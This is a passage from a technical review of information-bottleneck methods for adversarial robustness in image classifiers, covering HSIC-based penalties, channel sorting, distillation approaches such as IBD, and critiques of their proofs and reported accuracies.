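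Φ(x) = w² · P(Z = 1|x) · P(Z = −1|x)

For the fragile feature x2 = ±0.01 with w = 10,000, one of the two probabilities is about e⁻¹⁰⁰ at each data point, so Φ is about 4 × 10⁻³⁶. Yet changing x2 by 0.02 turns an almost certain +1 into an almost certain −1. The sensitivity is concentrated around x2 = 0, where Φ reaches 25 million, but the penalty does not capture it because no data lie there.

According to the paper, this form of the penalty encourages confident predictions. In the example, the network lowers its penalty by becoming so confident that its gradient vanishes around the data, though its output changes sharply a short distance away. This resembles the plateaus in the retest's plots of a CEB network. A low Fisher penalty could come from gradient obfuscation, so a network trained with the penalty needs the same checks as any other bottleneck model.

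Pensia and colleagues say their penalty has the same aim as adversarial training, but it uses derivatives at the original image rather than the loss at an attacked one. A worst-case guarantee would require a limit on sensitivity at every point within the attack budget around each image, and a large enough margin.

### Sorting robust features from fragile ones

A bottleneck can also help diagnose a trained network. Kim, Lee and Ro (2021), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, started with adversarially trained networks and kept their weights fixed. For each image, they added Gaussian noise to the output of the last convolutional layer and learned a separate noise level σₖ for each channel. The loss combined cross-entropy, which kept the prediction close to the true label, with β times a KL divergence, which kept each noise level close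 to the channel's natural variation.

They then compared each channel's learned noise variance with a threshold, the largest natural variance of any channel in that layer. They classed channels above the threshold as robust, reasoning that the prediction could tolerate a lot of noise there, and all others as non-robust. To test the split, they attacked the image, kept only one group of channels and passed it through the rest of the network. Accuracy for a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 was as follows:

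| Images | All channels | Robust channels only | Non-robust channels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.73% | 99.87% | 34.82% |
| PGD | 44.71% | 99.38% | 20.64% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 40.32% | 99.85% | 13.66% |

The robust channels still led to the right label after an attack, while the others became less accurate as the attacks grew stronger. The pattern also held on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and on Tiny-ImageNet, where the VGG network's robust channels reached only 77.59% accuracy under PGD.

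The 99% figures do not measure the robust accuracy of a usable classifier, because the method uses each image's true label to choose which channels to keep. A classifier would not have that label at test time, so it could not make the same choice. On clean images, the full network is 79.73% accurate, and discarding part of its features raises this to 99.87%, so the choice of channels must be passing on information about the label. The attacks also targeted the full network, and an attacker who knew which channels would remain could target those instead.

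A second experiment linked the non-robust channels to the errors that attacks cause. Kim and colleagues repeated the sorting on images that had been successfully attacked. With only the non-robust channels, the model predicted the wrong label that the attack had caused in about 93% to 98% of cases on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and in 56% to 66% on Tiny-ImageNet. They conclude that these channels are the primary cause of adversarial examples.

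That goes further than the evidence. By definition, the full set of channels gives the wrong label for all these images. If the sorting uses the true label to remove the channels that favour it, the remaining channels can be expected to still give the wrong one. The high agreement shows that the evidence for the two labels is largely in different channels, but it doesn't show that the non-robust channels were fragile before the attack.

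The split between robust and non-robust channels also depends on β. As β increased, fewer channels counted as robust, and above β = 5 some networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN were more accurate with the non-robust channels than with the robust ones. In networks without adversarial training, the method did not separate the two groups properly. It seems to work only on networks that adversarial training has already made robust, so it is not evidence that a bottleneck creates robustness.

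The paper also uses the split in an attack that increases the gradient through the non-robust channels. This attack reduced the adversarially trained VGG network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 27.4%, compared with 42.0% under AutoAttack. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the new attack penalises the L2 norm of the perturbation, while AutoAttack was run with a limit on the change to each pixel. The paper leaves the use of the separated features in a defence to future work.

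## Kernel dependence penalties on every layer

A bottleneck penalty can use the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) instead of an estimate of mutual information. HSIC measures how strongly two variables depend on each other, using pairwise similarities within a training batch. It needs neither noise in the code nor a model of the code distribution, so a developer can apply it to every layer of an ordinary network.

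### Dependence from similarity tables

Two variables can depend on each other and still have zero covariance. If X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, the covariance of X and X² is zero, although X determines X². The dependence shows up in the covariance between suitable functions of the two variables. In *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005) introduced the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which tests a whole family of functions at once. A kernel, a formula for the similarity of two points, defines the family, and HSIC adds up the squared covariances between its basis functions for one variable and those for the other. If the kernel is rich enough (called "universal"), HSIC is zero only if the variables are independent.

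For a batch of n images, the estimate is

HSIC(X,Z) ≈ tr(K_X H K_Z H) / (n − 1)²

K_X is an n by n table of the pairwise similarities between images, and K_Z is the corresponding table for their codes. The matrix H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ centres a table by removing its row and column averages, and tr adds up the diagonal of the product. The result is the same as centring both tables, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. HSIC is therefore high when similar images have similar codes and dissimilar images have dissimilar ones.

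For two images with similarity a and codes with similarity b, the estimate is (1 − a)(1 − b). It is zero only if the images or the codes are identical, so two points can't show independence. Three points are more informative. Suppose images 1 and 2 belong to one class and image 3 to another, and each image has similarity 1 to itself and 0 to the others. The label table K_Y has a 1 for each pair in the same class and a 0 elsewhere. If the code identifies the class, K_Z equals K_Y, the trace for HSIC(X,Z) is 4/3, and dividing by (3 − 1)² gives an estimate of 0.33. Other codes give the following estimates.

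| The code | HSIC(X,Z) | HSIC(Y,Z) |
|---|---|---|
| differs for every image | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| identifies the class | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| groups images 1 and 3 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| is the same for all | 0 | 0 |

The class code depends less on the image and more on the label than a separate code for every image does, and a bottleneck should reward this.

According to Greenfeld and Shalit (2019), in *Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion*, the HSIC estimate's bias shrinks like 1/n and its error like 1/√n. They used HSIC for a different kind of robustness, training models whose prediction errors are independent of the input so that they stay accurate when the input distribution changes.

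### HBaR

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, add HSIC to the usual loss. For a network whose layers output Z₁, …, Z_M, their method, HBaR, minimises

L + λx Σⱼ HSIC(X,Zⱼ) − λy Σⱼ HSIC(Y,Zⱼ)

where L is cross-entropy. The λx term penalises each layer for depending on the image, and the λy term rewards it for depending on the label. An earlier HSIC bottleneck, by Ma and colleagues, trained a network one layer at a time without backpropagation. HBaR trains all layers together, and comparing the images in a batch adds little computing time.

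Combining HBaR with adversarial training means replacing L with the loss on PGD-attacked images while still computing the HSIC terms on the clean images. The same two terms can be added to TRADES, which also penalises differences between the predictions for clean and attacked images, or to MART, which puts more weight on attacked versions of images the network already misclassifies.

Two codes can still get the same HSIC scores when only one is fragile. In the earlier example with x1 = 10y and x2 = 0.01y, the signs of x1 and x2 are equal on all the data, so both HSIC terms are the same for either code. Unlike the Fisher-information penalty, HSIC takes no derivative that could tell the two codes apart.

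### What the theorems establish

Wang and colleagues nevertheless present two theorems that link HSIC to robustness. Both concern a network with a single numerical output h(X) and any one of its layers, Z. The first states that

Var(h(X)) ≤ C · HSIC(X,Z)

where C depends on the maximum sizes of the functions involved. The second assumes that the input coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance σ². If no coordinate of the perturbation δ exceeds r, it states that

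E|h(X + δ) − h(X)| ≤ (r d / σ) · c(r) · HSIC(X,Z) + o(r)

where d is the number of input coordinates, c(r) contains the size limits and a factor that grows slowly as r shrinks, and o(r) is again a small remainder.

The proof of the second theorem starts with Stein's identity, a property of Gaussian variables:

Cov(Xᵢ, h(X)) = σ² E[∂h/∂xᵢ]

It then cuts off extreme values of Xᵢ and uses HSIC to bound the covariance on the left. This bounds the average slope of the output in each coordinate. Adding up the slopes and multiplying by r bounds the change in the output.

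The theorem puts δ outside the average, so it covers only an attacker who adds the same perturbation to every image, whereas a real attacker chooses a new one each time. The last step of the proof would allow per-image perturbations, because the inequality it uses holds separately for each image. But HSIC limits the absolute value of the average slope, |E[∂h/∂xᵢ]|, and an earlier step wrongly uses this as a limit on the average absolute slope, E|∂h/∂xᵢ|, which can be much larger. For h(x) = cos(10x) and a standard normal input, positive and negative slopes cancel to give an average of exactly zero, while the average absolute slope is about 6.4.

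Without that step, the argument bounds only |E[h(X + δ) − h(X)]| for a fixed δ. An attack that raises the output for half the images and lowers it for the other half could leave the average change at zero. The proof therefore doesn't establish the stated result even for a fixed perturbation, and it doesn't cover an attacker who adapts the perturbation to each image.

The assumption about universal kernels causes a problem for both theorems. Such a kernel can approximate any continuous function, but approximating a rapidly varying function may require a very large norm, which measures a function's complexity in the kernel's family. Greenfeld and Shalit's lemma limits this norm. Wang and colleagues limit only a function's largest value, which doesn't stop the function from oscillating.

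Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1. One code is −1 when x is below 0.5 and +1 above it. A second, striped code alternates between −1 and +1 over 100 stripes, each 0.01 wide. Both codes hold 1 bit about x and have a variance of 1. With a Gaussian kernel of width 5, the paper's setting for a one-dimensional input, the striped code's HSIC with x is about 2,500 times lower than the first code's. But adding 0.01 to x flips the striped code for almost every x, and the first code for only 1% of x values. Making the stripes narrower brings HSIC arbitrarily close to zero while the variance stays at 1, which contradicts the first theorem unless the network's functions also have a limited norm.

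Greenfeld and Shalit also omit a square root. They define HSIC as a squared norm but use it as an upper bound on covariance, when the bound should be the norm itself. If X and Z are the same fair coin and the kernel is 1 for equal values and 0 otherwise, HSIC is 0.25, but the covariance between functions of norm 1 can reach 0.5. With the square root restored, making HSIC 100 times smaller makes the bound only 10 times smaller.

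Even if both theorems hold as stated, they guarantee little about a useful classifier. A classifier that outputs +1 and −1 for two equally common classes has a variance of 1, so by the first theorem its HSIC can't be very small. Putting that minimum HSIC into the second bound, with the remainder from cutting off extreme values, gives an upper limit of more than 70 on the change in output for a CIFAR-10 image at r = 8/255 and σ = 1, although the output can't change by more than 2. The bound becomes small only for much smaller perturbations or for a classifier that gives nearly the same output for every image.

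The other assumptions matter less. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real inputs need not be Gaussian and hope to prove a more general result. Assuming a single output is a mild restriction, because one could apply the argument to each class score in turn.

### HBaR with adversarial training

The experiments used a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in 100 classes. PGD took 40 steps on MNIST and 20 on the other datasets. Each figure below is an average of five runs, with the result for the adversarial training method alone before the arrow and the result for the same method with HBaR after it.

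| Dataset and network | Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | PGD training | 98.40 → 98.66 | 89.63 → 94.35 | 86.62 → 91.57 |
| | TRADES | 97.64 → 97.64 | 93.27 → 93.49 | 89.66 → 89.99 |
| | MART | 98.29 → 98.23 | 93.55 → 94.64 | 88.36 → 89.99 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD training | 84.71 → 85.73 | 47.54 → 48.32 | 43.42 → 44.46 |
| | TRADES | 84.07 → 84.10 | 52.36 → 52.92 | 49.38 → 49.43 |
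| | MART | 82.15 → 82.44 | 53.67 → 53.89 | 47.97 → 48.21 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | PGD training | 86.63 → 87.91 | 50.59 → 51.17 | 47.25 → 47.60 |
| | TRADES | 85.66 → 85.61 | 55.67 → 56.51 | 52.71 → 53.53 |
| | MART | 85.94 → 85.52 | 49.46 → 51.81 | 45.48 → 46.99 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | PGD training | 59.91 → 63.84 | 25.38 → 27.21 | 20.91 → 21.61 |
| | TRADES | 60.29 → 60.55 | 30.96 → 31.57 | 26.91 → 27.46 |
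| | MART | 58.42 → 58.93 | 28.19 → 30.16 | 25.09 → 25.21 |

HBaR improved robust accuracy in all twelve comparisons and usually didn't reduce clean accuracy. On the photographs, the average gain under AutoAttack was only 0.6 points. The smallest gain, 0.05, is less than the standard deviation between runs, though most gains in the paper exceed two standard deviations. The gain of almost five points with PGD training on MNIST is an outlier, and much of it may be due to a weak baseline, since TRADES alone scored three points higher than PGD training alone.

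AutoAttack wasn't always the strongest attack. On the ResNet-18 trained with PGD, a PGD attack with a margin loss reduced accuracy to 41.17% without HBaR and 41.80% with it, about two points lower than under AutoAttack. HBaR's gain was 0.6 points under this attack, compared with 1.0 under AutoAttack.

The two HSIC terms have to be balanced. For TRADES on the Wide ResNet with CIFAR-10, AutoAttack left the following accuracies:

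- 52.71% with neither term
- 45.33% with only the penalty on dependence on the image
- 51.50% with only the reward for dependence on the label
- 53.53% with both

Each term on its own did harm. On MNIST, however, the image penalty alone reached 90.95%, most of the way from the 86.62% of plain PGD training to HBaR's 91.57%. (The paper labels this ablation as TRADES, but its first row matches the results for PGD training.)

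### HBaR without adversarial training

HBaR seemed to make a much larger difference on CIFAR-10 when Wang and colleagues trained on clean images alone. They tested each part of the loss separately, using the same PGD settings as before.

| Training loss | MNIST clean | MNIST PGD | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 99.23 | 0.00 | 95.32 | 8.57 |
| HSIC terms only | 30.08 | 9.47 | 19.30 | 8.58 |
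| Cross-entropy and image penalty | 11.38 | 10.00 | 10.03 | 10.10 |
| Cross-entropy and label reward | 99.33 | 0.00 | 95.50 | 1.90 |
| Full HBaR | 98.90 | 8.33 | 95.35 | 34.85 |

On MNIST, full HBaR stayed below the 10% accuracy of random guessing. On CIFAR-10 it reached 34.85% without reducing clean accuracy, but the result depends heavily on λx. With λy fixed at 0.05, Wang and colleagues obtained 23.73% at λx = 0.005, 34.85% at 0.006, 15.80% at 0.007 and 8.43% at 0.008. Clean accuracy barely changed over this range. If compression caused the robustness, one would expect it to rise and fall less abruptly.

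The HSIC values themselves also count against that explanation. In the last hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, HSIC(X,Z) was 3.45 with cross-entropy alone and 6.07 with HBaR, so the undefended network depended less on the image. On MNIST, a network trained with a small image penalty and no label reward had a value of 3.22, compared with 15.68 for HBaR. It classified 99.13% of clean digits correctly and none of the attacked ones. Wang and colleagues take such results as evidence that the label reward is essential. They also show that a low HSIC(X,Z) can go together with high clean accuracy and no robustness. (The estimator given above can't exceed about 1 with the paper's kernels, so these values must be on a different scale.)

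The PGD attack in this comparison may have been too weak. It left the undefended CIFAR-10 network with 8.57% accuracy, whereas in the retest by Korshunova and colleagues every undefended network fell to zero under a stronger sequence of attacks. Wang and colleagues ran AutoAttack on networks trained only on clean images, but they plot the results over several budgets without stating an accuracy at 8/255. HBaR did best overall among the bottleneck methods they compared, though they describe the gain as modest. The 34.85% figure is not its robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

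### IB-RAR: fewer layers and a mask

Xu, Perin and Picek (2023), in *IB-RAR*, kept the form of HBaR's loss but questioned whether it should include every layer. They trained several copies of VGG16, a 16-layer image network, each with the penalty on a different part. On CIFAR-10, only penalising the last block of convolutional layers or one of the first two fully connected layers gave noticeable robustness, with accuracies under PGD attack between 3% and 10%. Penalising any of the four earlier blocks gave at most 0.05%. Penalising the three useful parts together gave 35.86%, compared with 25.61% for penalising all layers.

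IB-RAR also removes some of the network's features. It estimates the HSIC between the label and each feature channel after the last convolutional layer, then uses a mask to set the 5% of channels with the lowest values to zero. Xu and colleagues based this on Kim and colleagues' finding that non-robust channels in that layer lower accuracy. Kim and colleagues chose channels using each image's true label, but IB-RAR applies one mask to all images, so it can work at test time.

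The mask had a surprisingly large effect on the VGG16, raising its accuracy under ten-step PGD from 12.39% with the HSIC loss alone to 35.86%. It did almost nothing for a network trained with cross-entropy, which scored 0.16%. The full method reached only 5.37% on ResNet-18. Removing one channel in twenty should not alone make a network three times as accurate under attack. Xu and colleagues suggest that adversarial noise disappears along with the discarded features, but this doesn't explain the difference between the two networks.

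They also tested an adaptive attack, which runs PGD on IB-RAR's whole training loss, including the HSIC terms, instead of cross-entropy alone. For the VGG16 trained without adversarial examples, the results were:

| Loss used by the attack | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 35.86% | 31.37% |
| Full IB-RAR loss | 15.38% | 22.64% |

The adaptive attack more than halved the headline figure, so the network's robust accuracy is at most 15.38%. More steps should make the attack stronger, since an attacker can keep the best image found along the way, but accuracy rose by seven points when the attack took ten times as many. The longer attack evidently missed adversarial examples that the shorter one had found. This suggests that the gradients were unreliable or the attack was badly tuned, and either way the true figure could be well below 15%. Xu and colleagues conclude that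 IB-RAR "is robust to the adaptive white-box attack", which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. They report neither AutoAttack nor any gradient-free attack.

Adding IB-RAR to adversarial training improved the VGG16's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images by an average of 3.07 points across three baselines (PGD training, TRADES and MART) and five attacks. Under PGD alone, the average gain was only 0.85 points, and the MART network did slightly worse with IB-RAR than without it. The gains were larger under FGSM and the other attacks. For the VGG16 with PGD training, at least, the gain held under a longer attack. Its accuracy under 100-step PGD was 44.60% with IB-RAR and 42.01% without it.

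Xu and colleagues compared IB-RAR with weak baselines. On CIFAR-100, their Wide ResNet with PGD training scored 39.88% on clean images and 9.74% under ten-step PGD, whereas Wang and colleagues had reported 59.91% and 26.05% for the same architecture, training method and attack budget. IB-RAR's best CIFAR-100 result under PGD, 23.44%, is below what Wang and colleagues got from adversarial training alone. Xu and colleagues trained all their networks for at most 60 passes over the data with one set of hyperparameters, and they note that IB-RAR speeds up convergence. Part of its improvement could come from this faster convergence, which would matter less if the baselines had trained to their full accuracy.

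### The adversarial information bottleneck

Zhai and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Information Bottleneck*, returned to mutual information but estimated it without adding noise to the code. The word "adversarial" in the title refers to a contest between two networks during training, and the method uses no adversarial examples. One network is the encoder. The other, T, receives an image and a code and learns to give higher scores to true pairs than to pairs in which the code belongs to a different image. The estimate comes from the formula

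I(X;Z) = max over T of { E_true[T(x,z)] − log E_mixed[exp T(x,z)] }

where the first average is over true pairs and the second is over mismatched ones. T tries to raise the value in braces, and the encoder tries to lower it while keeping its predictions accurate. This min-max problem resembles the one in adversarial training, but the opponent estimates information and doesn't alter images.

Any suboptimal T underestimates the mutual information. For example, if the image is a single fair bit and the code copies it, the mutual information is 1 bit, but a T that scores matching values 1 and different values 0 gives an estimate of 1 − ln((e + 1)/2) = 0.38 nats, or 0.55 bits. The encoder can therefore reduce the penalty by keeping information in a form that T doesn't detect, instead of discarding it. VIB's upper bound errs by overestimating the mutual information.

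Zhai and Zhang take two shortcuts that save time but can lower the estimate further. They update T with only one gradient step at a time instead of training it to convergence. They also give T only the pixels to which the code is most sensitive, and part of an image can't share more information with the code than the whole image does.

Zhai and Zhang plotted the trained network's I(Z;Y) against its I(X;Z) for each β. As β falls from a high value, both quantities rise at first. Beyond the knee of the curve, the code keeps gaining information about the image but hardly any about the label. They also claim that the β at this knee gives the best robustness against various attacks.

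The knee is a sensible place to look, because stronger compression starts to remove label information and so lowers clean accuracy. But Zhai and Zhang's evidence that robustness peaks there comes from MNIST under FGSM with ε = 0.1, where accuracy rose with β up to the knee and then fell. The position of the knee may also depend on how one measures information. A network without noise can give every image a different code, which identifies the image exactly however tightly the codes cluster. The compression in the plots therefore partly reflects the density estimate they used.

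Their wider comparison also included a version of FGSM that pushes the image towards a chosen wrong label, and DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear and moves the image towards the nearest decision boundary. On MNIST under FGSM at ε = 0.1, the adversarial information bottleneck scored 72.1%, dropout 36.1%, VIB 16.4% and an ordinary network 7.9%. DeepFool needed an average L2 change of 2.20 to fool the adversarial information bottleneck, compared with 1.86 for dropout and 1.13 for the ordinary network.

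The paper describes the method as the best across all datasets and attacks, but its results include two exceptions under FGSM. Dropout scored 39.7% to the method's 32.0% on Fashion MNIST at ε = 0.15, and 46.5% to 41.8% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.05. The comparison also lacks PGD, random restarts and AutoAttack. VIB had also looked strong on MNIST under FGSM, until PGD with restarts reduced its accuracy to zero. The DeepFool results don't rule out a similar failure here, since DeepFool also follows gradients.

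## Bottlenecks combined with robust teachers

HBaR and IB-RAR were most robust when their networks also trained on attacked images. Distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network, is another way to bring in adversarial training. For each training image, the teacher supplies a soft label, a list of probabilities such as 0.7 cat, 0.2 dog and 0.1 deer, which the student learns to predict. Some versions also train the student to reproduce the values that the teacher's layers compute.

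Carlini and Wagner designed attacks that defeated distillation from an ordinary teacher, which had looked like a defence in 2016. Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, recount this history and cite later work finding that the robustness comes from adversarial training and that distillation only transfers it. Recent methods therefore start from a robust teacher, meaning one already trained adversarially.

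### Soft labels and uncertain images

In an early combination of soft labels with a bottleneck, *Learning Robust Variational Information Bottleneck with Reference*, Qian, Chen and Huang (2021) used a teacher that was not robust. They trained this reference network on clean images, then trained a bottleneck network on attacked images to reproduce the reference network's output for the clean version of each image. They used the same kind of neural estimate as Zhai and Zhang for the compression term.

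They trained each network five times and attacked it with 40-step PGD. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Network | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.36 | 0.36 | 46.42 |
| Ordinary, PGD training | 97.51 | 88.34 | 67.08 |
| Ordinary, PGD training and reference | 89.98 | 0.36 | 71.65 |
| Bottleneck | 61.25 | 0.00 | 62.47 |
| Bottleneck, PGD training | 97.19 | 85.51 | 56.32 |
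| Bottleneck, PGD training and reference | 97.70 | 93.64 | 75.78 |

On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the plain bottleneck network did much worse than the ordinary one, although it had done better under FGSM. Korshunova and colleagues found the same reversal in their retest. Adding the bottleneck to PGD training also lowered accuracy in all three columns unless the reference network supplied the labels.

The CIFAR-10 results are not a credible measure of robustness. An undefended network kept 46.42% accuracy under attack, and the best figure, 75.78%, is higher than any on the RobustBench leaderboard, whose top networks are far larger. Qian and colleagues did not run AutoAttack. The MNIST results are also puzzling, because the ordinary network scored only 0.36% after PGD training with the reference network, as if it had never trained on attacked images. With that baseline in doubt, it is hard to tell how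 much the bottleneck adds to the reference labels.

*InfoAT* has no teacher and changes how much each image counts during adversarial training. Its premise is that images whose codes hold a lot of information about the input are easier to attack. The loss for one image is

CE(p(x_adv), y) + λ H(p(x)) ‖p(x_adv) − p(x)‖² − β H(p(x_adv))

where CE is cross-entropy, p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities and H is its entropy. The middle term penalises the network for changing its prediction under attack, and the penalty is larger for images it was unsure about. The last term rewards less confident predictions on attacked images.

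The paper justifies H(p(x)) as a lower bound on the mutual information, but this conflates two entropies. The information a predicted class Ŷ holds about the image is H(Ŷ) − H(Ŷ|X). The entropy of the probabilities for a single image belongs to the second term, which the proof sets to zero because a fixed network assigns each image one class. If Ŷ is instead treated as random, with the probabilities the network outputs, uncertainty about an image lowers the mutual information rather than raising it. The weight may still be useful because uncertain images tend to lie near a decision boundary, but that reason doesn't involve a bottleneck.

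A ResNet-18 trained with InfoAT reached 57.95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, compared with 53.92% for TRADES. The gap nearly disappeared under AutoAttack, where InfoAT reached 49.67% and TRADES 49.59%.

### From class means to teacher features

Information bottleneck distillation (IBD) brings in a robust teacher. Kuang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Information Bottleneck Distillation*, start from CEB, which pulls the codes of all cat pictures towards one learned mean. They object that a single label says too little about what the code of a particular picture should look like. IBD uses the teacher's features for that picture, T, as the target instead. The objective becomes

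I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z|T)

Since the teacher and the student each compute their features from the image alone, the chain rule gives

I(X;Z|T) = I(X;Z) − I(T;Z)

The penalty therefore leaves out any information that the student's code shares with the teacher's features. As in CEB, a learned or chosen distribution gives an upper bound:

I(X;Z|T) ≤ E[log p(z|x) − log q(z|t)]

If the two distributions are unit-variance Gaussians centred on the student's features f_s(x) and the teacher's features f_t(x), the bound is ½‖f_s(x) − f_t(x)‖². Reducing the penalty therefore moves the student's features closer to the teacher's.

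For the prediction term, Kuang and colleagues use cross-entropy with the teacher's soft label y_t in place of the true label. Combined with adversarial training, the loss for one image is

(1 − α) CE(h_s(x), y_t) + α CE(h_s(x_adv), y_t) + β Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖Tₜ(zₜⁱ) − Tₛ(zₛʲ)‖²

Here h_s is the student, zₜⁱ is the output of the teacher's layer i, and zₛʲ is the output of the student's layer j. Tₜ and Tₛ reduce those outputs to maps of the same size. The weight Aᵢⱼ determines how strongly student layer j has to match teacher layer i. Kuang and colleagues set α = 0.9 and β = 0.8.

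A training step goes as follows:

1. The teacher processes the clean image and outputs the soft label.
2. PGD attacks the current student. It takes ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255 and tries to move the student's prediction as far as possible from its prediction for the clean image, as in TRADES.
3. Both networks process the attacked image, and the program collects the outputs of their layers.
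4. An attention module summarises each layer by its average activations, scores how well each student layer corresponds to each teacher layer, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 for each teacher layer.
5. The program averages each layer's output over its channels, resizes the resulting maps and computes the weighted squared differences.
6. Gradient descent updates the student and the attention module to reduce the total loss.

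The true label appears nowhere in this loss. It affects the student only through the teacher's earlier training.

### Whether feature matching compresses

Kuang and colleagues describe IBD as a tighter approximation to the bottleneck objective than VIB. But their bound applies to I(X;Z|T), which can be small even when I(X;Z) is large. If the teacher's features T differ for every image, which is very likely for long lists of real numbers, then T already identifies the image X. In that case I(X;Z|T) is zero for every possible student, even one that keeps the entire image, so the exact objective would contain no compression penalty.

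The squared distance does affect training, but it doesn't measure compression either. Suppose the teacher has 512 independent Gaussian features, each with 100 times the variance of the noise. A student that copies them incurs no penalty even though its noisy code holds about 1,700 bits about the image, while a student that outputs the same code for every image holds no information and incurs a large penalty. In CEB, by contrast, a student that meets its target exactly can output only ten means, one per class, so its code can hold at most 3.3 bits.

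The training loss differs from the bound in two further ways. The formula assumes Gaussian noise in the features, but no noise is added to the student's features before the loss is computed. The loss also compares averages over channels, so a student could store any detail of the image as a positive value in one channel and an equal negative value in another without changing the average. Feature matching is therefore derived much like a bottleneck, but it does not bound I(X;Z).

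Matching a robust teacher's features on attacked images can also help by giving the student information about pixel distance that the bottleneck objective lacks. In the earlier example with x1 = 10y and x2 = 0.01y, the bottleneck objective does not distinguish a code based on the robust x1 from one based on the fragile x2. Suppose the teacher outputs x1 and the student outputs 1000·x2. They match perfectly on clean data, because both outputs equal 10y. But if y = 1 and an attack moves x2 from 0.01 to −0.09, the teacher still outputs 10 while the student outputs −90, and the feature-matching loss penalizes the difference.

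Clean images can supply some of this information too. If x1 varied between 5 and 15 within a class while x2 stayed at 0.01, a student that used only x2 could not reproduce the teacher's output even without an attack.

### The 2023 results

Kuang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and attacked them with an L∞ budget of 8/255. In the table, ARD, IAD and RSLAD are ordinary robust distillation methods, which use the teacher's predictions but not its features. The bottleneck methods also used attacked images in training.

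| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | PGD | AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.97 | 50.85 | 47.73 | 57.75 | 29.27 | 24.01 |
| TRADES | 83.74 | 52.73 | 49.58 | 58.57 | 29.88 | 25.27 |
| CEB | 82.87 | 52.94 | 48.87 | 55.17 | 30.12 | 25.36 |
| HBaR | 84.13 | 53.35 | 49.77 | 59.53 | 31.82 | 26.62 |
| InfoAT | 83.17 | 54.29 | 49.92 | 58.23 | 31.39 | 26.76 |
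| ARD | 83.94 | 52.16 | 49.17 | 60.58 | 29.07 | 25.62 |
| IAD | 83.24 | 54.24 | 50.63 | 57.08 | 30.60 | 25.84 |
| RSLAD | 83.38 | 54.27 | 51.52 | 57.72 | 31.01 | 26.73 |
| IBD | 83.17 | 55.13 | 52.11 | 58.10 | 33.59 | 29.21 |

These figures come from the checkpoint where each network did best against ten-step PGD on the test images, which slightly inflates every method's results. At the end of training, IBD's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 was still 52.05%, while that of plain PGD training had dropped to 41.58%. Much of that drop came from overfitting to the attacked training images, which all the distillation methods largely avoided.

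IBD shows no sign of gradient obfuscation. Its accuracy was 58.34% under the gradient-free Square Attack, well above the 52.11% under the full AutoAttack ensemble. Accuracy also stayed stable when PGD ran for up to 500 steps.

IBD's lead over RSLAD on CIFAR-10 is 0.59 points, and Kuang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 46.95% ± 0.54 under AutoAttack over three runs of PGD training with a similar network. If IBD and RSLAD vary that much between runs, the difference between a single run of each has a standard deviation of about 0.76 points, which is more than IBD's lead.

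IBD's 2.48-point lead over RSLAD on CIFAR-100 is too large to explain this way, but it shrank to 0.65 points (29.04% against 28.39%) when Takahashi and colleagues compared the two methods in 2026. On CIFAR-10 the gap was 0.29 points. IBD led each time, so it may have a real advantage, but probably a small one.

On ImageNet, IBD raised AutoAttack accuracy from RSLAD's 38.35% to 40.94% at a budget of 2/255, and from 26.53% to 27.74% at 4/255. Clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points at both budgets.

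### Where the robustness comes from

Kuang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method. The following AutoAttack accuracies are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Version | AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Full IBD | 52.11% |
| Each student layer matched to the teacher layer at the same level | 51.61% |
| No feature matching | 51.48% |
| True labels instead of soft labels | 48.35% |
| Soft labels from a non-robust teacher | 43.79% |
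| No attacked images in the student's training | 25.49% |

Leaving out attacked images lowers IBD's score by 26.6 points, and replacing the robust soft labels with true labels lowers it by 3.8. Removing feature matching, the supposed compression term, lowers it by only 0.6. Without that term, IBD is close to RSLAD, and the two have nearly the same score (51.48% and 51.52%).

Even the 0.6-point gain from feature matching may not be real. When the teacher was also a ResNet-18, the full method scored 51.46% in one comparison and 50.52% in another. The two comparisons may have used different ResNet-18 teachers, but the 0.94-point difference between them is larger than the gain.

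The 25.49% is impressive for a student trained only on clean images. CEB and HBaR scored zero under AutoAttack in the same setting, and for HBaR that is far below the 34.85% that Wang and colleagues measured with PGD. However, the IBD student's teacher was trained on attacked images, so the result shows that robustness can transfer through clean images but doesn't show that a bottleneck creates it. Kuang and colleagues don't report how much of the 25.49% came from soft labels and how much from feature matching.

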